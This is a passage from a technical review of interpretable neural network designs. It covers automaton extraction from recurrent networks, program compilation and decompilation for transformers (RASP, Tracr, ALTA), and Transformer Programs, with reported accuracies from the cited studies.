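An automaton can also be more accurate than the network it was extracted from. One of the grammars forbids three 0s in a row. After 40 passes through the data, a network was right on every short test string but on fewer than 1% of strings with 200 symbols. Nearly all strings of that length contain three 0s in a row, and the network wrongly accepted them. The extracted automaton made no errors on these 200-symbol strings, probably because an automaton returns to an exact state after every symbol, so small numerical errors can't accumulate. However, its fidelity on those strings was below 1%, so it described the network poorly even though it solved the task well.

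Second-order networks also yield better automata than other designs of similar size. In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared them with two popular gated designs, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose gates control how much of the state to keep at each step. They also tested simple additive networks and multiplicative-integration networks, which approximate second-order ones with far fewer weights. All the networks learned the training strings perfectly, and the gated ones learned fastest. Wang and colleagues again ran 130 extractions for each combination of design and grammar.

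In the two hardest grammars, changing any one bit of a valid string makes it invalid. Only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks ever produced a correct automaton for these grammars. Even on easier grammars, most designs rarely succeeded in more than half of attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gated networks may store their states in overlapping regions and use the gates to distinguish them. If so, an LSTM can learn a grammar even when clustering its states by distance cannot recover it.

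These results suggest that the readable design is no less capable on small regular grammars and may be more capable. In 2020, Wang and colleagues gave all designs about the same number of parameters and trained them on 20 harder problems with 50-symbol alphabets. Second-order networks scored 0.94 to 0.98 on a balanced measure of accuracy, while LSTMs scored 0.84 to 0.93. But the languages in these problems come from finite automata, so the task suits second-order networks.

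Dave and colleagues also tested languages that suit this architecture less. They trained more than 3,000 networks of four types on the Tomita grammars and four languages of balanced brackets, with ten random seeds for each setting. On the bracket languages, LSTMs and GRUs reached nearly 100% accuracy with fewer hidden units than second-order networks needed, but the automata extracted from second-order networks were more accurate across most sizes. The bracket languages therefore show a trade-off between ease of learning and the quality of the extracted rules. No automaton could be fully correct for these languages, because brackets can nest to any depth and an automaton has a fixed number of states.

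The same study compared clustering with L*. For networks fully trained on the Tomita grammars, the two methods gave similarly accurate automata, but L* sometimes returned an automaton with more than 200 states for a language that needs four. Clustering usually returned fewer than ten states. Dave and colleagues also stopped some training runs early, when the networks were at most 90% accurate. Clustering still gave fairly stable automata for these networks, while L* failed to produce a valid automaton from LSTMs and GRUs on two grammars.

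They conclude that clustering is the better method, but their test measures agreement with the true grammar, not with the network. L* may add states to reproduce the network's mistakes, which clustering leaves out, so the larger automaton could better describe what an imperfect network will do. This does not defend L* in every case, because some of its automata for the bracket languages did worse than guessing.

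### From automata to Python

A table of states becomes unwieldy when the state contains several numbers. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead turned trained recurrent networks into Python programs. Their four-stage method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks whose update is itself a small ordinary network, so it does not need a multiplicative design.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, as in the two versions of parity, so MIPS then looks for a simple set that leaves the network's behavior unchanged, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

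The third stage looks for bits or integers in the recorded states. If the states form four clusters, for instance, they may represent two bits. If they lie on a regular grid, each point may represent a pair of integers. The last stage searches for short formulas that reproduce the resulting lookup tables.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which stood for the output bit and the carried bit. The program that MIPS produced is the method taught in school, shown here with clearer names (the symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1):

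```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for a, b in zip(first, second):
        result.append(carry ^ a ^ b)
        carry = int(carry + a + b > 1)
    return result
```

The simplification stage makes the extracted programs much easier to read. In the task of summing the last five numbers, the program extracted with simplification stored those numbers and added them, while the program extracted without it was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

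MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. That rate measures only extraction, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is dated because current models write far better code, but MIPS's failures are still informative. It handled addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7.

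Some lookup tables contained a few wrong integers, which kept the search from finding a formula. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network stored information in continuous values, so it had no finite set of states to extract. Michaud and colleagues think better training and support for continuous variables would fix many of these failures. Their networks were tiny, with at most 81 state values and often only one.

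### What happened on text

Text provides a harder test of capability because no small automaton generates it. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a character-level language model with no nonlinear function in its recurrence. Each character x selects a matrix and a vector:

h(t) = W_x h(t−1) + b_x

They compared it with LSTMs on Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The scores are losses in bits per character:

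| Maximum parameters | LSTM | Input Switched Affine Network |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 320,000 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The switched network was worse than the LSTM at the smallest size and matched it at the largest. Choosing the matrix according to the character is essential, since a linear network that used the same matrix for every character did poorly, at 3.1 bits. The switched network also does much less arithmetic per character than an LSTM with as many parameters, because it uses only one of its 27 matrices at each step.

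Every step in this network is linear, so the score for the next character can be broken down exactly into separate contributions from all the earlier characters. After the text "annual reve", the network predicts "n", as in "revenue". Without the contribution of "annual", it would predict "r", as in "reverse". In an ordinary recurrent network, the effect of "annual" would depend on whatever came before it, so no such fixed sum exists.

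This account is much longer than a short list of rules. The largest network has 216 hidden units, so its 27 matrices contain about 1.26 million numbers. It is equivalent to a weighted automaton with 217 states (one extra to handle the added vectors), whose transition table is too large for anyone to read.

The switched network no longer matched the LSTM when the set of symbols was larger. When Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters, of which there are 729, the switched network's loss was 3.55 bits per pair and the LSTM's was 3.4, with 1.3 million parameters each. The switched network needs a separate matrix for each symbol, so with that many parameters it can have 216 hidden units for 27 symbols but only about 42 for 729.

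On the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger collection of text with capital letters and punctuation, the best switched network had 41 million parameters and reached 1.36 bits per character, while an LSTM with 44 million reached 1.1. Foerster and colleagues tuned both by hand, so tuning may explain a little of the gap, but 0.26 bits per character is a large difference.

The 2020 study by Wang and colleagues also found that their second-order network predicted words less well than their LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the second-order network had a perplexity of 93.8 and the LSTM 84.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the gap is about 0.11 in loss per word. This is weak evidence of how much worse second-order networks perform, because Wang and colleagues did not tune the networks carefully or give them equal numbers of hidden units.

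### Why these networks are hard to train

Multiplicative recurrences never became standard, partly because they are unstable. Applying 500 matrices in a row makes the state about 145 times larger if each matrix stretches it by 1%, and leaves less than a hundredth of it if each shrinks it by 1%. Ebrahimi and Memisevic attribute the past difficulties with these networks to the three-way product of weights, state and input.

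To fix this, they remove the additive terms from the update, leaving only the multiplication. They call the result a bilinear state transition, because it is linear in the state for a fixed input and linear in the input for a fixed state. Doubling the state at any step doubles all later states. The network can therefore rescale its state whenever the numbers become too large or too small, without changing the relative sizes of its values.

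Added terms break this property, and in some designs they also severely impair learning. Ebrahimi and Memisevic tested a restricted version whose matrices only rotate pairs of state values. Without added terms, it did modular addition almost perfectly on sequences longer than those in training, but with them it was close to chance. The full bilinear network did well either way.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic tested a recurrent network on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Each unit in the network multiplies its own value by a number that depends on the input. They fixed the recurrent weights at random values and trained only the final layer, which reads the answer from the state. After training on one odd example and one even example, the network classified 400-bit strings perfectly.

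This works because a unit that changes sign only at 1s tracks parity. A random network with many units almost certainly contains such a unit, and the final layer only has to select it. The method provably succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−H) for a network with H units. With added terms, accuracy was close to chance after two examples. The result depends on how well parity fits the design, so it is weak evidence of how much data other tasks need.

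Harder tasks required a trained recurrence. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained networks on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 500. One task was to add numbers modulo m, and another was to follow a random automaton with m states. The scores below run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect accuracy:

| Network | Addition, m = 10 | Addition, m = 50 | Random automaton, m = 10 | Random automaton, m = 50 |
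|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bilinear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Mamba, two layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Transformer, two layers | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The two-layer Mamba had learned addition perfectly at the training lengths, so its failure concerns length generalization, not the task itself.

The comparison favors the bilinear network in one respect, its number of weights. All the networks had states of 256 values, but a full bilinear update of that width needs 256³ weights, or about 16.8 million, while an LSTM's update needs about half a million. Despite its extra weights, the bilinear network needed no more data than the LSTM. Splitting the state into four independent blocks cuts the weights to a quarter and still gave perfect scores on the random automata, but a more compact factorization of the weights failed on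 the automaton with 50 states. These tests measure only whether a network tracks the state correctly, and extracting a table from it would be a further step.

### The step to larger language models

The number of weights is the main obstacle to using the full design at the scale of current language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a state of 1,000 values, one matrix per token would take 50 billion weights in a single layer. Replacing the one-hot input with a learned vector of 1,000 numbers reduces this to 1 billion, compared with about 2 million for a simple additive layer. Each token's matrix is then a weighted sum of 1,000 shared matrices, which is harder to read than a transition table. Parallel training also takes much more computation with full matrices.

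Language models already use related but more restricted layers, such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which keep each input-dependent matrix close to diagonal. But these layers also add terms from the input, and nothing in their design pushes the state toward a small set of points, so good performance would not show that anyone could extract an automaton from them.

These experiments tested fully multiplicative recurrences only at small scale. The largest such network was the 2017 switched network, with 41 million parameters, and none of the studies measured a compute multiplier. Ebrahimi and Memisevic leave open whether shrinking the weights would help at larger scale. They suggest that the large number of parameters might be an advantage in language modeling, where one network has to learn many tasks at once.

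## Programs compiled into transformers and programs recovered from ordinary ones

Each attention head in a transformer can draw on many positions of the text at once, and there is no single running state that researchers could cluster into the states of an automaton. A program that operates on whole sequences therefore describes a transformer better than a table of states does. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav proposed a language for such programs, RASP, in 2021. Other researchers have since compiled RASP programs into transformer weights and, more recently, recovered programs from transformers trained in the usual way.

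### A RASP program in three lines

A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. RASP has two built-in variables, one for the tokens and one for their position numbers.

An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. It corresponds to a transformer's MLP layer, a small network that runs separately at every position. Select compares every position with every other and returns a grid of 1s and 0s, where a 1 marks a position to read from. Aggregate then averages a variable over the marked positions. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to one attention head.

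Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use these operations to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "xacx" the program does the following:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
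| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

### How Tracr writes the weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The layers of a transformer pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Tracr must assign each variable a location in this vector.

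Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads. An MLP block acts as a lookup table if its inputs are categories. In each attention head, Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so that the selected positions get almost equal weight and the others get almost none. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after those it depends on, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and assembles the weight matrices.

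The compiled version of the fraction program has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One MLP layer computes is_x, and the attention head after it computes frac_prevs. Anyone with the list of labels can follow the whole calculation.

This layout wastes width because Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, including layers that never use it. Categorical variables take up especially many dimensions because each possible value needs its own. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, encoding the input tokens alone would take 50,000 dimensions.

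Lindner and colleagues tested how much of the width was necessary by freezing the compiled weights and training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. With eight, the compressed model discarded irrelevant inputs, such as the token "a", and stored the position numbers in overlapping directions. Much of the reduction therefore came from superposition, which the compiler was designed to avoid.

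Compression can also change the algorithm. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model (identical directions would give 1). The compiled model gave each possible target position its own dimension, while the compressed one seems to have stored the target position as a single number. The original program therefore no longer described the model exactly, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

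### Programs that exist but that training does not find

Tracr's lookup tables are a second source of waste, since a table over several variables needs an entry for every combination of their values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tables with rules that include only the conditions that matter. Recognizing 50,000 ten-letter words would take a table of 26^10 entries, or about 141 trillion, but only 50,000 rules.

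ALTA, which is both a language and a compiler, also allows loops. It does this by using the same weights in every layer, so that each layer is one pass through the loop. Its step-by-step program for parity gives every position a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a flag that marks whether the position has finished. The first position starts out finished. In each layer, the others apply this rule:

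```
if not done and done_left:
    parity = parity_left ^ parity
    done = 1
```

On the input 101, the first layer changes the second position to 1 and the second layer changes the third position to 0, the right answer for an input with two 1s. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers.

A larger ALTA program solves SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled model gets every example right with fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP layers, although its variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations. But it uses up to 512 layers, because the program breaks the task into many small steps.

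Such a model proves that a readable transformer can do the task with perfect accuracy, but not that training would find one. Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer to compute the parity of strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. All failed on strings with more 1s than any training string. A different ALTA program, which adds up the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd, fails in the same way if its table includes only the totals that occur in training.

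The adding program needs 31 rules to handle the training strings, and the step-by-step one needs seven, so training did not favor the smaller set of rules. Shaw and colleagues note that the adding program needs the fewest layers, which may be what mattered. Trained models with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers also generalized poorly on SCAN.

Shaw and colleagues got better results with more detailed supervision, training the MLP layers to reproduce every intermediate value of the step-by-step program and compiling the remaining weights. A version that used relative positions then generalized to the longer strings. But this kind of training requires having the program already.

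Compiled transformers also provide no evidence about how readability affects a language model's capability. A RASP program returns definite values, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and neither Tracr nor ALTA can express such a distribution. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. Without one, researchers can't compare its loss with an ordinary model's or estimate a compute multiplier.

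### Injecting a compiled algorithm into a language model

Researchers could instead add a compiled algorithm to a language model that keeps its learned weights. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried this with GPT-2-large, which OpenAI released in 2019. They compiled programs to count the x's in a text, add two numbers, and check whether each of three kinds of bracket balances.

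They then trained GPT-2-large further so that a linear map could translate its residual stream into the variables of the compiled model. The training objective also rewarded correct answers and penalized changes to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. To make the model rely on the program's variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto replaced the rest of the residual stream at one layer with that of another example. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same tasks and web text without the program. Perplexity in the table is for Shakespeare's plays, which were not in the training text:

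| Task | Accuracy without the program | Accuracy with the program | Perplexity with the program (569.7 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 100.0% | 99.9% | 569.9 |
| Addition | 99.7% | 95.0% | 572.4 |
| Counting | 99.8% | 99.2% | 571.4 |

The model lost almost none of its general ability. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, stayed within 0.1 points of the original 58.8%. Scores on two small classification tests rose in some cases and fell in others, both with the program and without it. These changes look like noise, but one random seed is not enough to be sure. The clearest drop was in addition, where accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

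However, the injected model does not reliably follow the program. The compiled counter gives the right answer when a text consists only of x's and when every "y" is replaced with "z", but the injected model was right on 21.9% of the first kind of text and 4.6% of the second. On sums that carry across every digit, such as 299 + 1, it scored 47.8%, slightly below the copy trained without the program.

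The injected model generalized well only on the bracket task, where it scored 98.5% on strings up to three times as long as those in training, compared with 88.6% for the ordinary copy. Adding noise to the program's variables hurt the bracket model more than adding noise in random directions, so the variables affect its answers. But the linear map makes only these variables readable, and the rest of GPT-2-large remains as hard to interpret as before.

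### Recovering a program from an ordinary transformer

If an ordinary transformer already contains a readable program for a task, a special architecture has less to offer on that task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in small GPT-2-style transformers, each trained from scratch on one task. Unlike Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer, their method does not require restricting the network during training to make it readable.

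The first step rewrites the network exactly as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP in which attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. At the input, the residual stream is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. An attention head scores position s, as seen from position i, by multiplying two such sums:

score(i, s) = (E·token_i + P·pos_i)ᵀ M (E·token_s + P·pos_s)

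E and P turn tokens and positions into vectors, and M contains the head's weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one of which is token_iᵀ (EᵀME) token_s. The matrix EᵀME has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so each entry measures how strongly the head links two tokens. Each term becomes a select line in the program. Later layers expand in the same way, with a separate variable for every path information can take through the network.

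Transformers contain layer normalization, which divides each vector by its own standard deviation. The method replaces this varying divisor with a constant, so the rewriting is exact only if the replacement does not change the network's behavior.

The resulting program can run to 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers of four heads each. In each layer, every head adds one new variable for each existing one, and the MLP layer then doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold. It starts at two and reaches 2,000 after three layers. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer then compares all pairs of those 2,000 variables, which takes 16 million lines in total.

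The second step is causal pruning. Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection and replace the signal through a closed gate with a constant. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to that of the original network. It starts with coarse groups of connections, so nobody has to write out the full program. The result counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network's predictions at every position that training scored. This tests fidelity, but because the surviving program consists largely of the network's own parts, agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than it would be for rules fitted only to the outputs.

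The last step replaces the remaining matrices and functions, where possible, with simple primitives from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". In the published programs, it replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of the projections that produce output scores, and 19% of elementwise operations. A person has to interpret the rest, usually from a heat map of the matrix or a sample of inputs and outputs.

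The program with 16,201,616 lines came from a network that finds the most frequent token in a string. Pruning left three lines, shown here with clearer names:

```
counts = aggregate(all_positions, token)
scores = project(counts)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "babc", the first line gives 1/4 for "a", 1/2 for "b" and 1/4 for "c". The next two lines turn these fractions into scores and probabilities, and "b" comes out highest. The program for a one-layer network on the same task started at 56 lines and shrank to an equivalent one. Programs for networks trained from ten different random seeds also shrank to equivalent ones.

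The program for a network that copies strings without repeated tokens was slightly longer. At each position, it records the preceding token. To continue a copy, it finds the position whose preceding token matches the current token and outputs the token at that position. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it writes 6 next because 6 follows 23 in the string. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads.

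### Whether readability and generalization go together

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted a network as generalizing if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. For the best network on each task, the results were:

| Tasks | Generalized and decompiled | Generalized but not decompiled | Neither |
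|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three failures on algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. Huang and colleagues expected this pattern because of an earlier conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. A network that relies on an assortment of shortcuts for short inputs would have no short program to recover.

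But the table compares only selected networks, because Huang and colleagues tried many sizes and training settings for each task and kept the network that generalized best. They also ran a fairer test, training ten networks on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks with fixed settings and different random seeds. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be turned into short programs. On one task, two networks yielded programs and none generalized, while on another all ten generalized and only seven yielded programs. Across the eight tasks, at least six networks must have done one but not the other. Generalizing and yielding a program are still strongly associated, even among networks trained on the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot fully explain the association.

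The range of test inputs also affects whether a network passes. A program had to match its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a failing network's answers were erratic. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but failed on long inputs, and required a match only up to 50. Three then passed the pruning test. The other three still did not, so an ordinary transformer can be almost perfect on familiar lengths even when this method can't extract a short program from it.

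One copying network reached 99.9% accuracy on strings of the lengths used in training before the method could decompile it. The method could decompile it only at the end of training, when its accuracy on long strings had risen from 81% to 99%.

The opposite problem occurred on five formal languages, where the networks generalized but the method failed to decompile them. One of these languages is the set of strings without three 0s in a row, which a four-state automaton can recognize. The transformer was right on every test string, but decompilation failed because the method could not replace the layer normalization with a constant. Other researchers had extracted correct automata for this language from recurrent networks, so the failure may reflect a limitation of D-RASP or the normalization step more than a lack of simple rules for the behavior.

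Another of the five is the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is 0. Theory suggests that a closely related version of RASP cannot express this language, but the network's accuracy on it was perfect. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy to expose the network's errors, in which case it may not have generalized as well as it seemed.

A network that generalizes may also use a different rule from the one that generated its data. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences generated by known rules. Under one rule, each number is the sum of the previous three, modulo 127, so a sequence might begin 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20. From the fifth number on, the sequence also follows a rule with only two terms, in which each number is twice the previous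 one minus the one four places before it, modulo 127.

When such a shortcut became available early in the sequence, the transformers learned it readily but did poorly on the first prediction, where the shortcut did not yet work. Giving that prediction 40 times as much weight in training led them to learn the original rule. An extracted program can therefore describe a network accurately without matching the textbook solution.

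Decompilation doesn't change the network, but replacing the network with the program would reduce accuracy somewhat. The final programs were right on about 95% of inputs, while most of the networks were right on nearly all of them. By contrast, some automata extracted from recurrent networks were more accurate than the networks themselves.

All of this evidence comes from transformers trained on synthetic tasks, and the ones in the decompilation study had only one to four layers and at most 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text varies so much. They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but did not test this.

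### Rules for attention in a pretrained language model

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary web text. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for rules for when a feature in an attention head's output becomes active, and did not try to recover a program for the whole model.

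They describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one item appears somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a particular item is present. If the city is Montreal, the same pattern does not promote "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often an item appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

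To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues score pairs of input features. A pair scores highly if the head's weights make the later feature attend strongly to the earlier one and the earlier one promotes the output feature. They keep the highest-scoring pairs and predict that the output feature will be active whenever any of these pairs occurs in the text. For one feature in the first layer, a single rule, "If" followed later by "then", was nearly enough to predict when it was active.

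Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads. Describing a majority of these features well took around 100 skip-gram rules each, but the fit was worse in higher layers. At that rate, the sample alone would take 1.44 million rules, far too many for a person to read as a description of the model.

Skip-gram rules also leave out exceptions. More than a quarter of first-layer features had an absence rule as well. For example, one feature became active at the end of web addresses, but less so if the word "twitter" had appeared, because that word drew attention away from the start of the address. When Friedman and colleagues added such words to the beginning of texts, the features became less active with each copy. Someone who looked only at texts that strongly activate a feature would probably miss these exceptions. Counting rules appeared in only a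 few examples, including a feature that became more active as the word "games" was repeated.

The test of the rules was fairly easy. It compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that did not activate it, leaving out weakly active cases. It also measured only whether a feature was active, not whether the rules could replace the attention head without making the language model worse. In the first layer, the input features correspond to individual tokens, so the rules are easy to read. In later layers, the rules refer to other learned features, which themselves need an explanation, and the method does not cover the MLP layers that help produce them.

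## Transformers with discrete bottlenecks

Recovering a program from an ordinary transformer works only if training happens to produce a short one. Some researchers instead restrict the transformer so that every network they train corresponds to a program. They do this with discrete bottlenecks, which force the network to make all-or-nothing choices, such as which variable an attention head reads or which position it copies from.

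### Training a network to make hard choices

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. A small change usually leaves an all-or-nothing choice exactly as it was, so the method gets no guidance. Researchers therefore start with a softened choice and harden it gradually. The network gives each option i a score z_i and mixes the options in the proportions

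p_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)

Here g_i is random noise, which makes training try different options, and τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature during training, known as annealing, moves the mixture toward a single option. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and no noise, the proportions are:

| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
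| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | over 0.9999 | under 0.0001 | about 0 |

After training, the network keeps only the option with the highest score. This can reduce accuracy if other parts of the network have come to rely on the mixture.

### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used annealing to train transformers that a fixed procedure converts into Python. Every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, as in Tracr's compiled transformers. Training selects three variables for an attention head: one to search with, one to search through and one to copy. It also produces a table that pairs each value of the first variable with exactly one value of the second. At each position, the head finds the nearest match and copies the third variable's value from there into a new variable. Other heads count matches, and the MLP layers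 are lookup tables with two inputs.

In one task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network must give the number that followed that letter earlier, so for "b3c4a3c" the answer is 4. The trained program was right on every test case and needed only two attention heads, which find and copy the number the same way induction heads do in language models.

In the Python version, each head is a function made of if-statements. The code should give the same outputs as the hardened network, so any loss of capability comes from the network rather than the translation.

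Friedman and colleagues tested programs on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of up to eight tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The best programs got over 99% of output tokens right on five tasks, 98.4% on "double histogram" (counting how many distinct tokens occur as often as each given token), and 75.7% on ranking tokens by frequency.

Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, and the gap grew with the size of the problem. Both lost some accuracy when the maximum length rose from 8 to 16, and more when the vocabulary also grew to 16. The Transformer Programs lost much more, and in the hardest setting their accuracy was over 50 percentage points lower.

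Most of this gap seems to come from training, not from what the design can represent. A correct program for reversing a string needs only two layers with one head each, but at the larger size, training from random starting weights got only about 24% of tokens right. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention choices and the MLP's input variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they also trained the second head's choice of variables, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

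The gap was much smaller on language tasks. In the table, the simple baseline for named entities gives each word its most frequent label, and the other baselines use only word counts. The scores are accuracies, except for named entities, where F1 combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names found:

| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
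|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities in news (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Topic of news article | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The last three tasks are weak tests of capability, because counting words works almost as well as either transformer. Classifying questions depends more on how the words combine, and on that task the program was three points behind. The program's lead on named entities is evidence in its favor, but both networks were small and had no pretraining beyond their word vectors.

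The programs are also longer than their tasks require. The program for reversing a string had 713 lines even after automatic pruning. One sorting program used rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling an early position and a 4 when filling a late one.

### Whole answers and the final hardening

An answer with one wrong digit is a wrong answer, but it still raises the share of correct tokens. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was right. Their best programs scored:

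| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Adding numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Better-balanced training data and a larger network raised the addition score to 76.3%, but the improved program still gave 31 as the sum of 19 and 22. Lee and colleagues did not train ordinary transformers on these tasks, so the scores don't measure how much of the failure is due to the constraint.

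The softened network allows a partial comparison. In one addition run, it got 90.5% of whole answers right at an early stage, while the program extracted then got 14.2%. Training continued as the temperature fell, and the final score was 56.1%. In another experiment, five networks all exceeded 99.8% on the double histogram while their choices were still soft, but only one finished at 100%. The other four ended between 32% and 97%. Much of the capability was therefore lost when the choices were hardened, and a better training method might avoid this loss.

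The design itself may cause some of the loss in capability. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for adding n-digit numbers needs n + 2 layers because each layer passes the carry along by one digit. Their program for ranking by frequency needs only two layers, but its lookup table grows roughly as N^V for inputs of length N with V possible values. Lee and colleagues do not claim that these are the smallest solutions.

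Readable code helped Lee and colleagues fix one error. A program that counts how often each value occurs was right on every sampled test, but an automatic checker found that it answered 6 for seven copies of the number 4. They could see in the code that the program counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because 7 was never an answer in the training examples. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. This fix supports Rudin's argument that readable models help analysts improve their data.

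The frequency-ranking programs were harder to understand. Each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular wrong answers but could not recover the whole algorithm.

### The adaptive version

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve both the training and the attention. As the temperature falls, their method gradually replaces the softmax formula with sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero:

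p = (1 − α) · softmax + α · sparsemax

The share α rises from 0 to 1 during the transition. Even at a temperature of 1, sparsemax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0, while softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second change lets attention heads blend their one-to-one tables with continuous scores when the table's choice is uncertain. A third adds positional information to the counting heads.

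Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8% on the double histogram and from 76.4% to 80.8% on ranking by frequency. The programs also became shorter, from 1,334 lines to 894 for frequency ranking. But the gain on the double histogram depends on a weak baseline, since the original Transformer Programs had scored 98.4% on it in the 2023 experiments.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement on frequency ranking. Their implementation of the adaptive method averaged 65.0% token accuracy over five runs, compared with 81.8% for the original method. Differences in implementation may explain part of this, but the adaptive version has not reliably closed the gap.

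### The Discrete Transformer

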